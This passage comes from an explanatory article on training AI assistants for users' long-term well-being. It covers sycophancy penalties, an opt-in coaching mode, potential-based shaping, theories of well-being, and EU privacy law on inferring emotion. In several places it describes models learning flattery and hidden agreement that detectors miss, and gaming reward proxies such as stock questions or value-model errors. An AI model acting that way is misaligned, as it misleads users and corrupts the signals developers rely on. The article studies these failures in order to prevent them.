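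corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement,

where agreement is 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't. They choose the smallest λ that stops training from making agreement more common:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average of e^(β × reward) for agreeing replies / the same average for correcting replies),

or zero if this comes out negative. When every agreeing reply earns exactly 1 point more than every correcting reply, λ is 1, and the model in the example goes on agreeing 20% of the time however hard it trains.

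Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all models that agree no more than the original did, the one trained with the penalty is closest to the model that ordinary training would produce. The penalty doesn't remove any sycophancy the original model already had.

They haven't tested the formula in training. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy when a program picked the best of several replies. In training, a model could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as presenting only the facts that favour the user. The method also requires knowing which beliefs are false, which is much harder for a family quarrel than for a trivia question.

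Zhang and colleagues tried two penalties of their own, and the effects varied from run to run. The first, which penalised approval of simulated users who wanted reflection or analysis, lowered approval in one run and raised it in another. In a third, approval fell in conversations like those in training but rose by 9.5 percentage points on new posts that asked for honesty. The second penalty applied only to approval of people at fault. Its first version made training collapse. A revised version removed the unwanted approval in one run, part of it in another and none in the third, though it protected deserved approval better than a blanket penalty did. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend either penalty, and they didn't try Shapira and colleagues' exact formula.

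### An opt-in mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues make the broadest proposal. They want companies to offer at least one widely available mode that aims at long-term well-being. Users would have to switch this mode on, and the ordinary assistant could stay as it is.

Users of the new mode would choose a role for the model. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the model disagrees, it should briefly explain why by pointing to the user's own goals or the evidence. The user can then overrule it or switch modes. The model should also watch for patterns such as lost sleep or repeated requests for reassurance. If it notices one, it could slow the conversation down and name the pattern before suggesting outside help.

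Anderson and colleagues describe three possible training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as tolerating ambiguity, inviting the user to see another person's perspective, and offering support without endorsing the user's view. For the user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals, "They're probably just busy" would presumably score badly because it settles the matter too soon. Researchers would still have to check whether these features lead to better lives. A model could also learn to earn high scores by ending every reply with a stock question such as "How might she see it?"

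A more expensive option is a value model, a program that reads part of a conversation and predicts how things will eventually turn out. The developer can then immediately reward a reply that improves the prediction, but training the model requires many conversations with known outcomes.

The signal that takes the most resources comes from comparing whole conversations, or series of them. The developer rewards those that end with less regret or greater clarity over those that leave people wishing they had seen the problem sooner. The developer doesn't have to work out which reply led to the outcome, but someone has to collect the outcomes over time.

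Anderson and colleagues would use these signals alongside separate targets for helpfulness, truthfulness and the user's control. They also want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, and constraints on harm to other people. A score for one user's well-being doesn't measure effects on others, such as a brother she never calls.

### Potential-based shaping

Developers who reward each improvement in a prediction risk teaching the model to raise the prediction instead of the outcome. Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng and two colleagues introduced in 1999, provides early feedback without changing which behaviour earns the most overall. Each stage of a conversation has a number called its potential, Φ, which could be the value model's prediction. In the simplest version, every reply earns

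bonus = Φ after the reply − Φ before the reply,

and Φ counts as zero once the conversation is over. The model still receives the real reward when the outcome is known.

Suppose a conversation has three replies. The prediction starts at 0.4, rises to 0.5 and then 0.7, and counts as 0 once the last reply ends the conversation. The bonuses are +0.1, +0.2 and −0.7, which add up to −0.4. If the prediction had instead fallen to 0.3 and then 0.2, the bonuses would have been −0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, with the same total. Whatever the model writes, the bonuses add up to minus the starting prediction, so only the real reward can make one conversation earn a higher total than another.

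This helps with timing but not with choosing the goal, as Anderson and colleagues point out. If the real reward is how cheerfully the user writes at the end, a flattering model will still score higher, and shaping may help it learn to flatter faster. Because outcomes take weeks to arrive, a developer might also be tempted to train on the predictions alone. The guarantee would then no longer hold, and the model could gain reward from every mistake in the value model.

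### Whether better product design is enough

Some people would keep training models on users' preferences and fix the problems through product design, for example by adding buttons for the roles described above. Companies can change a product faster than they can retrain a model. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval will keep working against such features.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments give this reply some support. A written request for honesty, which resembles choosing the coach role, gave no measurable protection. The model did follow users' goals when they were stated in training, so a role button probably needs a model trained to follow the chosen role. Even then, offering roles doesn't by itself improve the model's judgement.

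Others defend approval as the right default because it produces assistants that most people find easy to use, while a model that pursued users' long-term good might seem intrusive or preachy. An opt-in coaching mode meets this objection by leaving the default unchanged, but this also limits its benefits, since the people most attracted to flattery may be the least likely to turn it on.

### Whose idea of a good life

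Optimising for well-being requires some view of what well-being is. *Positive Alignment* groups the philosophical answers into four families. Hedonic theories define well-being as happiness. Desire theories define it as getting what one wants, including what one would want if better informed. Objective list theories hold that some things, such as close relationships and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want them. Perfectionist theories focus on developing virtues and human abilities.

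The choice of theory affects what counts as a failure. In the earlier example, a man stops minding his badly paid job because a model keeps telling him to expect nothing better. He is better off on a simple hedonic theory, but he may be worse off on an objective list theory if he has given up on a more worthwhile life. A Buddhist might welcome the man's loss of craving but not a false belief about his prospects.

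A developer who picks one theory and trains on it for everyone can be accused of paternalism, or overriding people's choices for their own good. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes guidance that users have authorised from goals that someone else defines or enforces on their behalf. It compares good guidance to the advice of a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client but lets the client decide. Anderson and colleagues also rely on choice, reversibility and openness about what each mode optimises for. They admit that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and want companies to audit these too.

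Some scores impose less of a particular view of well-being than others. The Satisfaction with Life Scale lets people weigh the parts of their lives as they like, whereas an LLM rater with a PERMA rubric applies someone else's list of what matters. Letting users choose the measure would help, but they wouldn't be agreeing to every way of raising the score, such as having the model lower their expectations so that they feel more satisfied with life.

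### Consent and privacy

Scoring well-being means having a program read messages about divorces, debts and illnesses. Anderson and colleagues respond to the objection that this is surveillance by asking companies to collect as little data as possible, and only from people who opt in. This protects users who decline, but not the friends and relatives mentioned by users who opt in. Some safeguards also need more data. For example, an assistant has to keep a record of someone's conversations to notice that they have slept badly for weeks.

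The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, but its definition excludes most text. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, which are data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as images of their face (European Commission, *Article 3*). It prohibits inferring emotions from such data at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere, it classifies emotion recognition systems as high-risk (Future of Privacy Forum, *Red Lines under EU AI Act*). Under guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, the ban does not cover inferring emotions from written text, and the law firm CMS lists this among its examples of permitted systems.

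Another law firm, Freshfields, notes that typing style counts as biometric data. An employer who inferred anger from the rhythm of an employee's typing could therefore break the ban, but inferring it from her words would not. By the same logic, a score that used her tone of voice in a voice chat would fall under the ban, but one based on the transcript probably would not. Calling the system a wellness programme wouldn't exempt it, because the medical exception doesn't cover general monitoring for stress or burnout.

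This distinction is hard to defend scientifically. Recital 44 of the Act justifies the restrictions because emotion inference is unreliable and people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The studies of dialect, race and language described earlier found similar problems in text. The bans that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added in July 2026 cover intimate images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not inference from text.

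A system that the AI Act permits may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to another post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series. The GDPR covers information about any identifiable person and gives special protection to health data, including mental health data. A company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process health data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this kind of protection can extend to data that reveal something sensitive only indirectly. A program that infers depression from a user's chats therefore probably produces health data, even if the user never mentions a diagnosis. It is less clear whether a life satisfaction score counts as health data, because being dissatisfied isn't an illness.

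Data without special protection are still subject to the GDPR's ordinary rules. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken several of these rules by using AI to analyse emotions in customers' and employees' voices. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data but ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It stressed that employees are in a weak position to object. The same concern would apply if an employer scored staff well-being from their written messages.

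Privacy rules can also make it harder to check a score for bias. To find out whether the score works equally well for Black and White users, a developer needs to know users' race, which the GDPR also specially protects. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation extends this permission to other AI systems, but only in exceptional cases where the processing is strictly necessary.
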